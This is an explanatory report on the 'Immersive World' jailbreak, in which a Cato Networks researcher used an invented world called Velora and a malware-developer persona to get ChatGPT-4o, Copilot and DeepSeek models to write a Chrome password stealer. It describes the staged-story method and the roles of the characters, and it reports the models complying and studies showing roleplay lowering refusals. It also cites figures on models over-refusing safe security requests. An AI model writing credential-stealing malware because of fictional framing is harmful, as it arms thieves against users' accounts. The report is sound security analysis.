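# The "Immersive World" jailbreak: how a Cato Networks researcher got chatbots to write a Chrome password stealer

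## What did Cato Networks do, and what did it report?

Immersive World is a jailbreak, a way of getting an AI chatbot to produce what its makers meant it to refuse. The user draws the chatbot into a made-up story in which writing malicious software is ordinary work. On 18 March 2025, the security company Cato Networks reported that one of its researchers, Vitaly Simonovich, had used the method to get chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and the Chinese company DeepSeek to write programs that steal passwords saved in Google's Chrome browser. According to the press release announcing the work, *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* (2025), Simonovich had no experience writing malware. The company concluded that AI had given rise to the "zero-knowledge threat actor", an attacker who lacks the skill to write malware and relies on AI for it. OpenAI denied that anyone had circumvented its safeguards.

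These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on very large amounts of text, including program code, to generate text or code in reply to what a user types. The training text covers harmful subjects as well as harmless ones, so developers train the model further to refuse certain requests and add filters that screen its inputs and outputs. The press also calls these safeguards guardrails. In a jailbreak, the user gets around them by wording or staging a request so that the model doesn't refuse it, without breaking into the company's computers or altering the model.

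Simonovich wanted the chatbots to write infostealers, malware that collects passwords and other private data from an infected computer. They matter to companies because a criminal with an employee's password can often log in as that employee. Forbes' *New AI Attack Compromises Google Chrome's Password Manager* (2025) reported that infostealers had compromised 2.1 billion credentials.

Cato sells networking and security to businesses as a single cloud service. Its research team, Cato CTRL (Cyber Threats Research Lab), includes former military intelligence analysts, data scientists and academics, and studies threats partly through Cato customers' traffic. The jailbreak appeared in the team's first annual report, Cato Networks' 22-page *2025 CTRL Threat Report* (2025), which focused mainly on AI. Much of the report did not concern jailbreaks. The team had analysed 1.46 trillion network flows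 from more than 3,000 corporate customers in 2024, and used them to track, among other things, how quickly those customers were adopting ChatGPT, Copilot and similar tools. In the second annual report, published in March 2026, Cato Networks (2026) again argued that generative AI was lowering the barrier to sophisticated attacks.

Cato sells protection against threats, so it had a commercial interest in the result. In its press release, it moved within a few lines from describing the experiment to calling for "proactive and comprehensive AI security strategies". This interest is no reason to doubt that the experiment took place, but it is a reason to separate what Simonovich observed on his test machine from what Cato forecast for companies worldwide.

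Readers have to sign up to get the report, so most of the public details come from trade outlets that read it. The fullest descriptions of the procedure are SecurityWeek's *New Jailbreak Technique Uses Fictional World to Manipulate AI* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researcher Proves GenAI Tools Can Develop Google Chrome Infostealers*. Simonovich gave more details in an August 2025 interview with VentureBeat.

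### The experiment

Cato CTRL asked Simonovich to attempt his own jailbreak for the report. He first invented a world called Velora, where malware development is a legitimate discipline and people consider advanced programming and security concepts basic skills. Velora had three characters, and the adversary was Dax, a system administrator. Simonovich had the model play Jaxon, the best malware developer in Velora. Kaia, a security researcher, gave Jaxon technical guidance. In one prompt that Cato published, Kaia tells Jaxon where Dax has hidden his secrets, so Simonovich seems to have written at least some of his instructions as Kaia.

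Cato calls this approach "narrative engineering" and says it worked because the story "effectively normalized restricted operations". In other words, a request for a password stealer looks alarming on its own, but in Velora it is a routine job for Jaxon, and a refusal would be out of character.

Simonovich first settled the rules and the background. He then opened a new session with the model, gave its character a motive, and gradually steered the plot toward his real objective. "I slowly walked him throughout my goal," he told VentureBeat. At first the story had Dax hiding a secret somewhere in Windows 10, with no mention of a browser. Simonovich placed the secret in Chrome's password manager later, when the model already had a role, an opponent and a task under way. He kept the characters consistent throughout and presented each new piece of work as a challenge within the story.

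VentureBeat describes the first code as error-prone and reports that ChatGPT fixed it over repeated rounds of debugging. Tech Monitor, which also drew on the report, describes the same cycle, in which the model produced a version, the researcher gave feedback, and the model revised it. Programmers go through the same rounds when they use chatbots to write ordinary software.

Simonovich got a working password stealer from ChatGPT after six hours. VentureBeat generalized from this that anyone could get "any enterprise AI tool" to produce malware in less than six hours, but no comparable time is public for the other chatbots. It is unclear whether the six hours include inventing Velora, which a second user could skip by copying it, or only the conversation that followed.

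To test the program, Simonovich stored fake credentials in Chrome 133's password manager in a controlled environment, and the program retrieved them. "This validates both the Immersive World technique and the generated code's functionality," the Cato researchers wrote in the report, as quoted by Forbes. Cato said the method worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot, and two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3. In its publicity, Cato refers to three tools because it counts DeepSeek once.

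### What the researcher contributed

In a passage that SecurityWeek reproduces, Cato wrote that crafting malware with an LLM "requires collaboration between humans and machines" and added, "We offered suggestions, feedback, and guidance." According to Cato, though, nobody told the models how to extract or decrypt Chrome's passwords.

If that is right, the models had to supply the knowledge of how Chrome stores passwords on a Windows computer and turn it into code. Simonovich chose the target, wrote the story, kept the conversation on course and judged when the program was finished.

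The feedback is harder to assess because it can carry a good deal of information. A complete beginner can copy an error message back into the chat, and that alone may be enough for the model to find its mistake. It takes more knowledge to notice that a program has run without errors but returned the wrong result, or to suspect which part is at fault, yet this also counts as "feedback". Cato has published only snippets of the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Simonovich's help a beginner could have given. They must also rely on Cato's account that he gave "guidance" but no information on how to extract passwords, and on where Cato drew the line between the two.

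Although Simonovich is described as having "no prior malware coding experience," his biography on Cato Networks' site, *Vitaly Simonovich*, credits him with more than nine years in cybersecurity. He led teams of security analysts and researchers at Incapsula and Imperva before joining Cato in 2023, where he concentrates on the security of LLMs and is particularly interested in jailbreaks. He also teaches cybersecurity at local colleges and, in his spare time, solves "capture the flag" challenges, which are competitive hacking puzzles. VentureBeat reports that he started as an electrical technician in the Israeli Air Force and taught himself security research.

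None of that contradicts Cato, because a person can spend a career analysing attacks without ever writing an infostealer. But Simonovich knew what an infostealer does, where a browser keeps valuable data and how to set up a safe test, and he was better placed than most people to devise a jailbreak. It is unclear from the public accounts whether he could already program. Some of them stretched the claim, although the experiment's only participant was a security professional. VentureBeat wrote that the method needed "no coding", and Anvilogic's *New LLM Jailbreak "Immersive World" Proves AI Can Be Manipulated* (2025), a summary by another security vendor, extended the result to "non-technical users".

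### What "fully functional" meant

Cato described the program as a "fully functional" infostealer for Chrome 133. In the test, this meant that it ran on a computer Simonovich controlled and read the fake passwords he had saved there. A criminal would also have to get the program onto a victim's computer, get the victim to run it, avoid detection by antivirus software, and have the passwords sent back. The public accounts describe no test of any of these steps.

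The difficulty of reading the passwords depended on how Chrome protected them in early 2025. Chrome encrypts saved passwords with whatever the operating system provides, which on Windows was a service called the Data Protection API. Google (2024) explained that this service protects stored data from other users of the same computer and from certain attacks on the hardware, but not from a malicious program running under the logged-in user's account. Windows treats such a program as acting for the user, who is entitled to the passwords. Infostealers had long taken advantage of this.

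Google wrote that post to announce a remedy, app-bound encryption. A service that runs with higher privileges than ordinary programs ties the encrypted data to the identity of the application that stored it, and decrypts the data only when the request comes from that application. Malware can still try to gain higher privileges or interfere with Chrome itself, but Google expected antivirus software to detect such behaviour more easily.

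Google introduced the new protection, app-bound encryption, in Chrome 127 in July 2024, at first only for cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. The announcement said passwords would follow "in future releases" but gave no version number. The best available clue is the list of changes in NirSoft's *ChromePass v1.63*, a password-recovery utility, which associates app-bound encryption of passwords with Chrome 135. By about the middle of 2025, the change was also affecting the rival browser Firefox. A developer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, noted in *Attempt to feature-detect application-bound encryption for Chrome-based browser migrators* that it prevented Firefox from importing Chrome users' passwords directly.

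So the passwords in Simonovich's test, on version 133, probably had only the older protection. A third party's list of changes is thin evidence for an exact date, and Google would need to confirm it. If the date is right, the models had to write a familiar type of program that exploited a weakness Google had publicly described eight months earlier. They did not have to defeat Chrome's stronger protection or find a new flaw in the browser. This fits VentureBeat's report that Google declined to review the code when Cato offered it, because of similar samples. A program that worked on version 133 might well have failed, without further work, on a version that protected passwords with the new scheme.

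The program could still do harm, because people who had not yet updated would have remained exposed and old techniques still steal passwords. But the age of the techniques affects how much knowledge the task required of the models, since methods used for years appear often in the public text and code that models are trained on.

### What the public accounts leave out

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Cato chose not to disclose the complete code. That is understandable, since a full release would have given a password stealer to anyone who wanted one. But withholding the code means that independent researchers cannot run the program, see how well it works or compare it with infostealers already in circulation. Only fragments of the prompts are public, so nobody else can repeat the experiment as Simonovich conducted it.

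The accounts also don't give the number of attempts. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single working program could come from a method that succeeds nearly every time or from one that succeeds once in thirty tries. It would help to know how often the models refused and how many versions of Velora Simonovich discarded. Infosecurity Magazine writes that he succeeded with "all four GenAI tools tested", which suggests that no chatbot resisted altogether but doesn't show how often the method worked.

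Results for each model are just as scarce. Cato's press release uses the plural "infostealers", but in the sentence Anvilogic quotes from the report, the four models produced "a fully functional Google Chrome infostealer", in the singular. The output sample in Infosecurity Magazine came from the ChatGPT-4o version, and the six hours and the debugging also concern ChatGPT. For Copilot and the two DeepSeek models, the public has little beyond Cato's statement that the method worked, so their programs may have been as good as ChatGPT's or may have needed far more help.

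The most serious omission is that none of the accounts describes how the same models responded to a plain request without Velora or Jaxon, such as a blunt demand for a password stealer or a neutral technical question about reading one's own saved passwords. If the models had refused the plain request and then complied inside the story, that would be good evidence that the story made the difference. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the models would have written much the same code for anyone who asked in ordinary technical language.

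## Did the fictional story get past the models' safeguards?

Cato said the story got past the models' safeguards, but OpenAI disagreed. Etay Maor, Cato's chief security strategist, said in the company's press release that the technique "should have been blocked by GenAI guardrails. It wasn't." In a statement that Forbes added to its story on 21 March 2025, OpenAI said the code in Cato's report did "not appear to be inherently malicious" and the scenario was "consistent with normal model behavior" and "not the product of circumventing any model safeguards". The company also pointed out that ChatGPT writes code but does not run it.

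OpenAI was commenting on "the generated code shared in the report", which may have been only extracts, because Cato did not publish the whole program.

Both companies could be right, because Maor was talking about what the safeguards ought to stop and OpenAI about what they were built to stop. Immersive World was a jailbreak only if, without the story, the chatbot would have refused to write the program. If ChatGPT would have written it anyway, OpenAI was right that Simonovich did not get around a safeguard, but Maor could still argue that there should have been one.

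### Why a story could make a difference

A chatbot usually has little information about its user beyond what the user types. It generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including any role or setting the user has given it, so the same request can get different replies in different contexts. Linder, Segal and colleagues at the security company Irregular report an example in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave three leading models two requests for identical actions, one of which began with an openly malicious preamble. All three models refused that request and complied with the other, so the outcome depended on the stated purpose, which a user can make up.

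*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) measured how roleplay affects refusals in four small open models. The researchers gave the models harmful requests from two standard test sets, first plainly and then, unchanged, inside four roleplay scripts. The models refused 41 to 99 percent of the plain requests, depending on the model and test set. Inside the scripts, average refusal rates were between 0 and 10 percent. For three of the models, the roleplay runs also left out the default system message (standing instructions that precede the conversation), so the scripts may not account for the whole drop.

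They also looked for the cause inside the models. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form, and compared the model's internal states on the two. They then scored how much of the difference remained under roleplay, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 meaning none. On one test set, when roleplay had overturned a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer began. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but little of that distinction remained when they began to answer. When the researchers edited the internal states at that point to reverse the change, the models refused again.

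This makes Cato's explanation plausible, though the scripts used professional settings such as historical analysis, and none built a world over hours of conversation. The models were also much smaller than the ones Cato tested. DeepSeek-R1 has nearly fifty times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the largest of the four.

The slow pace of the story may also have helped. Simonovich steered the plot toward his goal in stages, and a safeguard that checks one message at a time may miss a harmful request if no single message looks harmful. Linder and colleagues call this "request segmentation" and count it among the main weaknesses of judging requests individually. The term only partly fits Velora, however, because the malware-developer role and the eventual mention of Chrome's password manager were both warning signs that a safeguard could have detected.

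### Why the story may have been unnecessary

Code that reads a browser's saved passwords is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, and the code alone does not show which one its author intends. People use such code to back up their passwords or recover them from an old computer, as with NirSoft's ChromePass, and Firefox used it to move passwords from one browser to another. Security testers use it to find out what a thief could take. A model that has learned from many such programs might write another for anyone who asked.

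A program's purpose is clearer when it hides from its user or sends the passwords to a stranger. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Simonovich's program did either. A password recovery tool would have passed the same test.

Specialists also find the line hard to draw. In *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), three security experts rated, on a scale of one to four, how far pieces of demonstration code would take someone toward a usable attack. Pairs of experts gave the same rating in only 52.5 percent of comparisons, but agreed in 82 percent on whether the code fell in the safe or risky half of the scale.

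The story could even have made Simonovich's task harder, because Velora was full of talk about malware, which a plain question about recovering one's own saved passwords would not mention. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports a small test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to work on harmless code with misleading names. The model refused in none of five runs with the original prompt, but in all five when the prompt presented the task as security work. Five runs are very few, and the model is newer than any Cato used.

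### The comparison that would decide it

To settle the matter, researchers would need a fixed set of requests for password-reading code. They would put each request to the same model in openly criminal words, in neutral technical words and inside the Velora story, starting a new conversation each time, and record how often the model refused and how often the resulting program worked. The results would favour Cato if the model refused the neutral version but complied inside the story, and OpenAI if it complied equally with both. A model might also refuse only the criminal wording, in which case the story would be one of several ways to avoid that wording.

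The neutral conversations would have to be as long as the fictional ones and include as much help, since hours of feedback might lead to a working program even without Jaxon.

Each version would also need many runs. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to write stories, users who resubmitted a refused prompt with essentially the same text got past the refusal about 36 percent of the time. A single success after a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the story made the difference. Even ten runs of each version may be too few. If a model complied five times without the story and nine times with it, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

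Comparing one study's refusal rate for plain requests with another study's rate for requests framed as a story would not show whether the story got past the safeguards. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen collections of prompts that ask for malicious code and concluded that their refusal rates are not comparable, because the collections contain different kinds of requests and use different scoring methods.

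Cato has published no such comparison, but two other groups have run partial ones. The first is *Exploring the Cybercrime Potential of LLMs*, by Çetin, Birinci and colleagues. It is often described as a University of Kent study, but three of its authors are at Sabancı University in Turkey and one is at Kent. In August 2024 they tested whether six LLM services would help with keyloggers, programs that record what a person types. They sent each service six direct prompts and five scenario-based prompts, ten times each, and counted how often it complied. They tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini both on the web and through the API, the connection that other software uses.

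| Service | Direct prompts | Scenario-based prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web | 51 of 60 (85%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| GPT-4o, API | 33 of 60 (55%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| Gemini, web | 37 of 60 (62%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Gemini, API | 0 of 60 | 0 of 50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60 of 60 (100%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59 of 60 (98%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |

Scenarios made a large difference with GPT-4o through the API. Llama 3 always complied, with or without one, and the zeros for Gemini's API may reflect error messages more than refusals. The web version of GPT-4o matters most because it is closest to what Simonovich used. It complied with 85 percent of the direct prompts, so a scenario could not raise that rate much. This supports OpenAI's phrase "normal model behavior" but does little to address Maor's complaint that the safeguards should have stopped such code.

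Keyloggers differ from password readers, and the scenarios were workplace pretexts rather than invented worlds. The scenario prompts also avoided words that suggested bad intent, so the study cannot separate the effect of the setting from that of the milder wording.

In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating them. They wrote 320 requests for malicious code, gave them to models directly, and then altered each one with eleven known jailbreak methods. One method places the request inside nested fictional scenes, and another replaces the most incriminating words with harmless ones.

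DeepSeek-R1, one of Cato's four models, refused 54 percent of direct requests but only 20 percent of those in the fictional scenes. It refused 21 percent after the harmless rewording, so the story worked about as well as rewording the request. The fictional scenes made almost no difference to OpenAI's o1-preview, which refused 70 percent of direct requests and 69 percent of fictional ones. A DeepSeek model for programmers refused more often in the fictional scenes, going from 70 percent to 100 percent. Across all 29 models, the average refusal rate was 51 percent in the fictional scenes and 32 percent after the rewording.

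Small differences between these figures mean little. Li and colleagues used three LLMs to score the jailbreak replies, and DeepSeek-R1's overall refusal rate ranged from 25 to 50 percent depending on which LLM scored them. Each test also used a single prompt, whereas Simonovich kept his story going for a whole conversation. Still, the tests compared the same malicious requests with and without fiction, and the results suggest that Velora may have mattered a good deal on one of Cato's models and very little on another.

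They also found that the models' defences were weak for this type of malware. Under the jailbreaks, the models refused 38 percent of requests for information theft, the category closest to an infostealer, compared with about 71 percent of requests for programs that spread malware or knock services offline.

### Judging code by its text alone

Six months after Cato's announcement, OpenAI published *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of ChatGPT accounts it had banned, whose users seem to have exploited dual-use code for real crime. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. The users wanted tools for stealing credentials, controlling other people's computers and avoiding detection.

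According to OpenAI, the model refused their direct requests for malicious programs, such as keyloggers. They asked instead for components, including code to read the credentials a browser stores, and probably put them together elsewhere. OpenAI could not check what they did outside ChatGPT. It found no sign that they had gained abilities unavailable from public sources, and it again described the outputs as "not inherently malicious" unless someone used them maliciously outside its platform.

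OpenAI had used almost the same words about Simonovich's code, yet this time it banned the users. It could do so because it also had the Telegram posts, evidence that one operator ran several accounts, and a record of how that operator reworked the same code from one conversation to the next. In the longer report that contained the case, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI explained that much suspicious activity falls into a "gray zone", so it studies patterns of behaviour more than single exchanges. It placed many requests from a group of Korean-language users in that zone. They had used ChatGPT to write and debug scripts for extracting passwords saved in Chrome, which sounds very much like Simonovich's program, and OpenAI banned them too.

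"Not inherently malicious" is a weak defence of what ChatGPT did in Velora. OpenAI applied the phrase to code that it believed criminals were using, and it also fits much of the code that a model should not write for someone who has announced a plan to steal. The safeguards could have used the conversation as well as the code. In it, a malware developer was to extract an adversary's passwords, which is very different from a person asking for help to recover their own.

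OpenAI could answer that the adversary was imaginary. Capture-the-flag puzzles also ask players to find a secret an opponent has hidden, and a model that refused every such game would be of little use to people learning security. The story therefore contained both warning signs and an innocent explanation for them.

The October case also partly supports Cato. If ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, and the criminals had to collect their program in pieces, then Simonovich achieved more by using a story to get a whole one. But safeguards change. GPT-4o complied with most direct keylogger prompts on the web in August 2024, while OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its models had refused such requests. Cato published its results between those dates, and neither finding shows how ChatGPT would have responded to a plain request for a password reader in early 2025.

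Linder and colleagues propose that developers judge a request by its technical content and ignore its stated purpose. Developers would consider how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm it could do and how much expertise it would supply, then weigh these against the answer's value to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. Under this policy, Velora should have made no difference, because a password reader would get the same rating with or without the story. They concede that an attacker could still split a job into harmless-looking requests, as the Russian-speaking users did, so they recommend additional controls that examine many prompts together. They also suggest that users who verify their identity could get wider access.

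Stricter refusals also hinder defenders. When Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models in 2026, five refused every request the study classed as risky, but also between 28 and 62 percent of the safe ones.

### Novelty and later tests

Cato called Immersive World a "new LLM jailbreak technique", but fictional framing was known before 2025. Chowdhury and colleagues cite jailbreaks from 2023 and 2024 that used personas and fictional scenarios. One of them, DeepInception, is the source of the nested scenes that Li and colleagues tested. Cato's claim can therefore only apply to the particular form Simonovich used, a detailed world with a fixed cast that he kept up until the program worked.

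Nobody appears to have published results from repeating the experiment on 2026 models. Cato Networks' *2026 Cato CTRL Threat Report* (2026) presents five other discoveries. Saebo and colleagues tested current models, but their tests concerned flaws in existing software and did not involve Velora. Those tests would make a useful starting point, because if a model reliably refuses risky requests, researchers can check whether a story changes that.

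Framing still has a strong effect on newer models, at least for less dangerous requests. *DeflectBench* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 would write fallacious arguments, and found that all four almost never refused when the prompt framed the task as coaching. It is unknown whether any of them would write a password stealer in response to the Jaxon story.

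## How did the companies and the press respond?

Once Simonovich had a working program, Cato contacted the three companies whose chatbots he had used, as well as Google. The coverage gives no date for these messages. By 18 March 2025, when Cato published its report, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had confirmed receipt and DeepSeek had not answered.

### What each company did

DeepSeek still had not replied by August 2025, according to VentureBeat, and there is no public sign that it changed anything. It had released R1 and V3 for anyone to download, so a fix to its own chatbot would not have reached the copies other people were running.

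OpenAI confirmed that it had received Cato's report. On 21 March, it gave Forbes its statement denying that anyone had circumvented a safeguard. It said it had "carefully reviewed" the report and invited researchers to send security concerns to its paid bug bounty programme or to a feedback form for model behaviour. VentureBeat later wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged the disclosure but not engaged further. That may be accurate about OpenAI's dealings with Cato, but it omits the statement to Forbes.

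Simonovich had not tested Google's Gemini chatbot, but Cato offered Google the code because the program read passwords from Chrome. Google, the company best placed to assess the code, declined to look at it. The March coverage gave no reason for the refusal. VentureBeat reported one, concerning similar samples, only in August.

Microsoft's response is the hardest to establish. In March, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Microsoft had acknowledged receipt but said nothing more. Five months later, VentureBeat reported that Microsoft had fixed Copilot and credited Simonovich. It also mentioned a fix that took weeks, presumably Microsoft's, since it reported no other. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft fixed Copilot after March. VentureBeat did not explain what Microsoft changed, so the fix could have been anything from a filter for the Velora prompts to a broader defence against fictional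 framing.

Microsoft does not appear to have publicly confirmed VentureBeat's claim, so the claim rests on VentureBeat, which had interviewed Simonovich. Microsoft used to thank researchers for AI safety reports on a web page, which it replaced with a new list in July 2026, according to its *We value your research*. A surviving copy of the old page, *Acknowledgements*, lists only one person, credited on 31 January 2025. That copy probably predates any credit to Simonovich, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim.

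### Why a jailbreak is hard to report

A jailbreak is harder to fix than an ordinary bug because there is no single faulty line of code to find, change and test. A model goes along with a story because of how its developers trained it, and the same tendency lets it write fiction or play a game. Microsoft could have blocked the names Velora and Jaxon in minutes, but a user could have changed them just as quickly. Blocking every story about malware would also have blocked novelists and teachers. In a 2026 statement about its model Fable, Anthropic said it suspected that no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

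Bug bounties also tend to reward flaws that let an attacker harm another user of the product. In a jailbreak, the user gets the output they asked for in their own conversation, and any harm happens later, outside it.

OpenAI's bug bounty excluded jailbreaks when it launched in April 2023. It also excluded getting ChatGPT to write malicious code, according to *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*, a copy of a story from The Verge. If those exclusions still applied in March 2025, the bounty that OpenAI recommended in its statement to Forbes would not have paid for Simonovich's finding, and the feedback form would have been the better way to report it.

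Google had a similar policy. In March 2025, its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session, as well as the use of an AI product to do something harmful that other tools already make possible. These rules cover Google's own AI products, so they did not apply to Cato's report, but the second exclusion follows much the same reasoning as Google's reply about similar samples. Google started a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025 and again excluded jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google wanted people to report such problems through the products themselves.

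In February 2025, shortly before Cato published, Microsoft added more products to its Copilot bounty and offered up to $5,000 for flaws of moderate severity (*Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*, 2025). Under the current rules, problems with the content of a reply do not normally earn a reward, though researchers can still report them as "AI derived harm" (*Copilot Bounty Program*). Microsoft revised its exclusions twice in February 2025 and again that September, so the wording may have been different when Cato made contact.

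Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, which supplies models for Copilot. A jailbreak that works on both ChatGPT and Copilot could therefore end up with neither company handling it, particularly if OpenAI does not regard it as a jailbreak. Microsoft also allows public credit for a report that earns no money but leads to a fix. That would fit VentureBeat's account of Simonovich's case, which mentions a fix and a credit but no payment.

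In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty, for safety problems that are not conventional security flaws. It pays, for example, for attacks in which someone else's text takes control of a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain outside the programme, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Immersive World would have trouble meeting that condition, because nobody has identified a discrete step that would stop it.

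Anthropic, whose models Cato did not test, has gone furthest towards treating jailbreaks as reportable flaws. In July 2026, Anthropic invited researchers to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 and published a draft scale for rating them, noting that the industry had no agreed one. The scale has five levels and depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
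- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the method into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find the method

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer starts at the lowest rating, no matter how easy it is to copy. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have rated highly, but it would add nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw.

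Immersive World would probably rate low on this scale, since programs that read Chrome's passwords already existed. The scale also gives more weight to helping experts than to helping novices, and Cato's warning was about novices. But a low rating would not mean the model should comply, because Anthropic includes password stealers in the malware that Fable 5's filters are supposed to block outright.

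### How the companies treat security requests now

OpenAI now relies much less on the model's own refusal. Its 2026 account of preparations for GPT-6 Astra describes trained refusals, separate classifiers that screen for abuse, and checks after the conversation that can lead to action against the people involved. The account bans of 2025 were one such action. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added classifiers that examine the model's internal activity. These might help against a story like Velora, because Chowdhury and colleagues found that small models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while roleplay was suppressing their refusals.

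In February 2026, OpenAI also launched a scheme, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), that gives verified defenders wider use of its models for security work. Simonovich could make Kaia a security researcher in Velora simply by writing that she was one, but a real user who wants the extra access has to establish their identity and gain OpenAI's trust.

OpenAI extended this approach in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted defenders. Models had often been refusing many defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The standard version refuses advanced security tasks such as writing a program to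 prove that a flaw is exploitable, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports, and at first only a limited group could use the model for such tasks. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

These restrictions are mainly a response to abilities far more advanced than reading saved passwords, and they don't show how a current ChatGPT model would treat Simonovich's request.

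Microsoft's 2026 guidelines are more useful for judging a chatbot's reply after someone has reported it. Their "Malicious Uses" category covers output that greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed to do harm, especially if it supplies tools that the public cannot readily get. Simonovich's program fits only part of that description. If Cato is right, Copilot supplied expertise he lacked, but similar programs were easy to find. Microsoft decides whether such reports are in scope but does not rate their severity. Its new list of credited researchers requires a rating of at least "low", so it is unclear how a report like Cato's would earn public credit today.

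Google has put more emphasis on using AI for defence. In October 2025, Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* announced its AI reward programme and introduced CodeMender, an AI agent that automatically improves code security. The programme's rules cover which reports Google will pay for, but not which security requests Gemini should refuse.

### How the story changed in the press

Some of the exaggeration began with Cato Networks. Its press release generalized from one researcher's test to the claim that "any individual, anywhere, with off-the-shelf tools, can launch attacks on enterprises". The researcher, Simonovich, worked for a security company and had not attacked an enterprise.

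Advanced Television's *Cato Networks reveals AI tools can steal passwords* (2025) repeated much of the release on the day it came out. Its headline obscured an important point, that the chatbots wrote a program and Simonovich ran it. Infosecurity Magazine and SecurityWeek added much more from the full report, including the characters, the browser version and the companies' replies. But SecurityWeek also repeated, without challenge, Cato's view that the test proved AI could turn novices into experienced attackers.

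Forbes ran its story on 19 March under the headline "New AI Attack Compromises Google Chrome's Password Manager". The test had used only fake passwords, but a reader could easily conclude from the headline that someone had broken into Chrome and that a new flaw put its users' passwords at risk. Two days later, Forbes obtained a statement from OpenAI, which was the most useful addition to the March coverage. It also asked Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek for comment, but the updated story contains no reply from them.

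The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm from AI, includes the Forbes story as report 5011, with its headline and OpenAI's denial. The story's inclusion does not mean that anyone had a password stolen.

HotHardware's *Researcher Alarmingly Tricks DeepSeek And Other AIs Into Building Malware* introduced two clear errors. It described Simonovich, a security professional, as having "no prior coding experience", whereas Cato had said only that he had never written malware. It also referred to a vulnerability "found in the Chrome 133 browser", although Cato had not claimed to find one.

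VentureBeat revived coverage in August 2025 with an interview that added the six-hour figure and the fullest list of company responses. It also made the broadest claims. VentureBeat extended the result to any enterprise AI tool and wrote that the method bypassed "all current safety controls", although Simonovich had tested only four models, none of them from Google or Anthropic. It also wrote that the AI thought it was helping to write a novel and never realised it was making malware. Cato's test did not measure what the models recognised, and the fictional scenario openly cast the model as a malware developer.

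VentureBeat also linked the experiment to LAMEHUG, malware used against Ukraine and attributed to the Russian state hacking group APT28. While running on a victim's computer, LAMEHUG sent requests to an LLM and carried out the commands it received. VentureBeat called this proof that Simonovich's research was "now an operational reality". But APT28 is an experienced group, and the article describes no jailbreak in LAMEHUG, so the case is weak evidence that a beginner could repeat what Simonovich did.

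That same month, The Economist's *From ChatGPT to deepfakes*, which the Australian news site The Nightly reprinted, opened with Jaxon and Velora. Its account was closer to the experiment. It said that Simonovich had "collaborated with ChatGPT" and made no claims about other chatbots. The article was mainly about money. It cited IBM's finding that AI had played a part in one in six data breaches the previous year, and Deloitte's estimate that generative AI could enable $40 billion of fraud by 2027. It also noted that the growing threat had been good for security companies, a group that includes Cato.

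The two August articles give different prices for Xanthorox, a criminal AI service. VentureBeat put it at $250 a month and The Economist at "as little as" $150, so they may have been describing different plans. Neither article mentioned that OpenAI had denied the jailbreak five months earlier.

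## Can people without the skills now make working malware?

In Cato Networks' press release, Simonovich made the modest claim that "the barrier to creating malware is now substantially lowered with GenAI tools". The release then made a much larger claim, concluding that anyone, anywhere, could attack a company. For that to be true, a beginner would have to get working code from a chatbot and then carry out the rest of an attack with it. The beginner would also have to get further with AI than with the malware that criminals could already buy or copy. That difference is called uplift, and a chatbot can write working malware without giving a beginner much of it.

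Most of the early support for Cato's claim came from employees of security vendors. SC Media's *Popular AI tools tricked to create malware for Chrome browser* quoted two of them, neither of whom addressed whether a beginner could have done what Simonovich did. Jason Soroko of Sectigo said the research proved that a jailbroken LLM can produce harmful instructions and disinformation. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace cited her own company's research, in which 74 percent of security professionals called AI-powered threats a significant issue.

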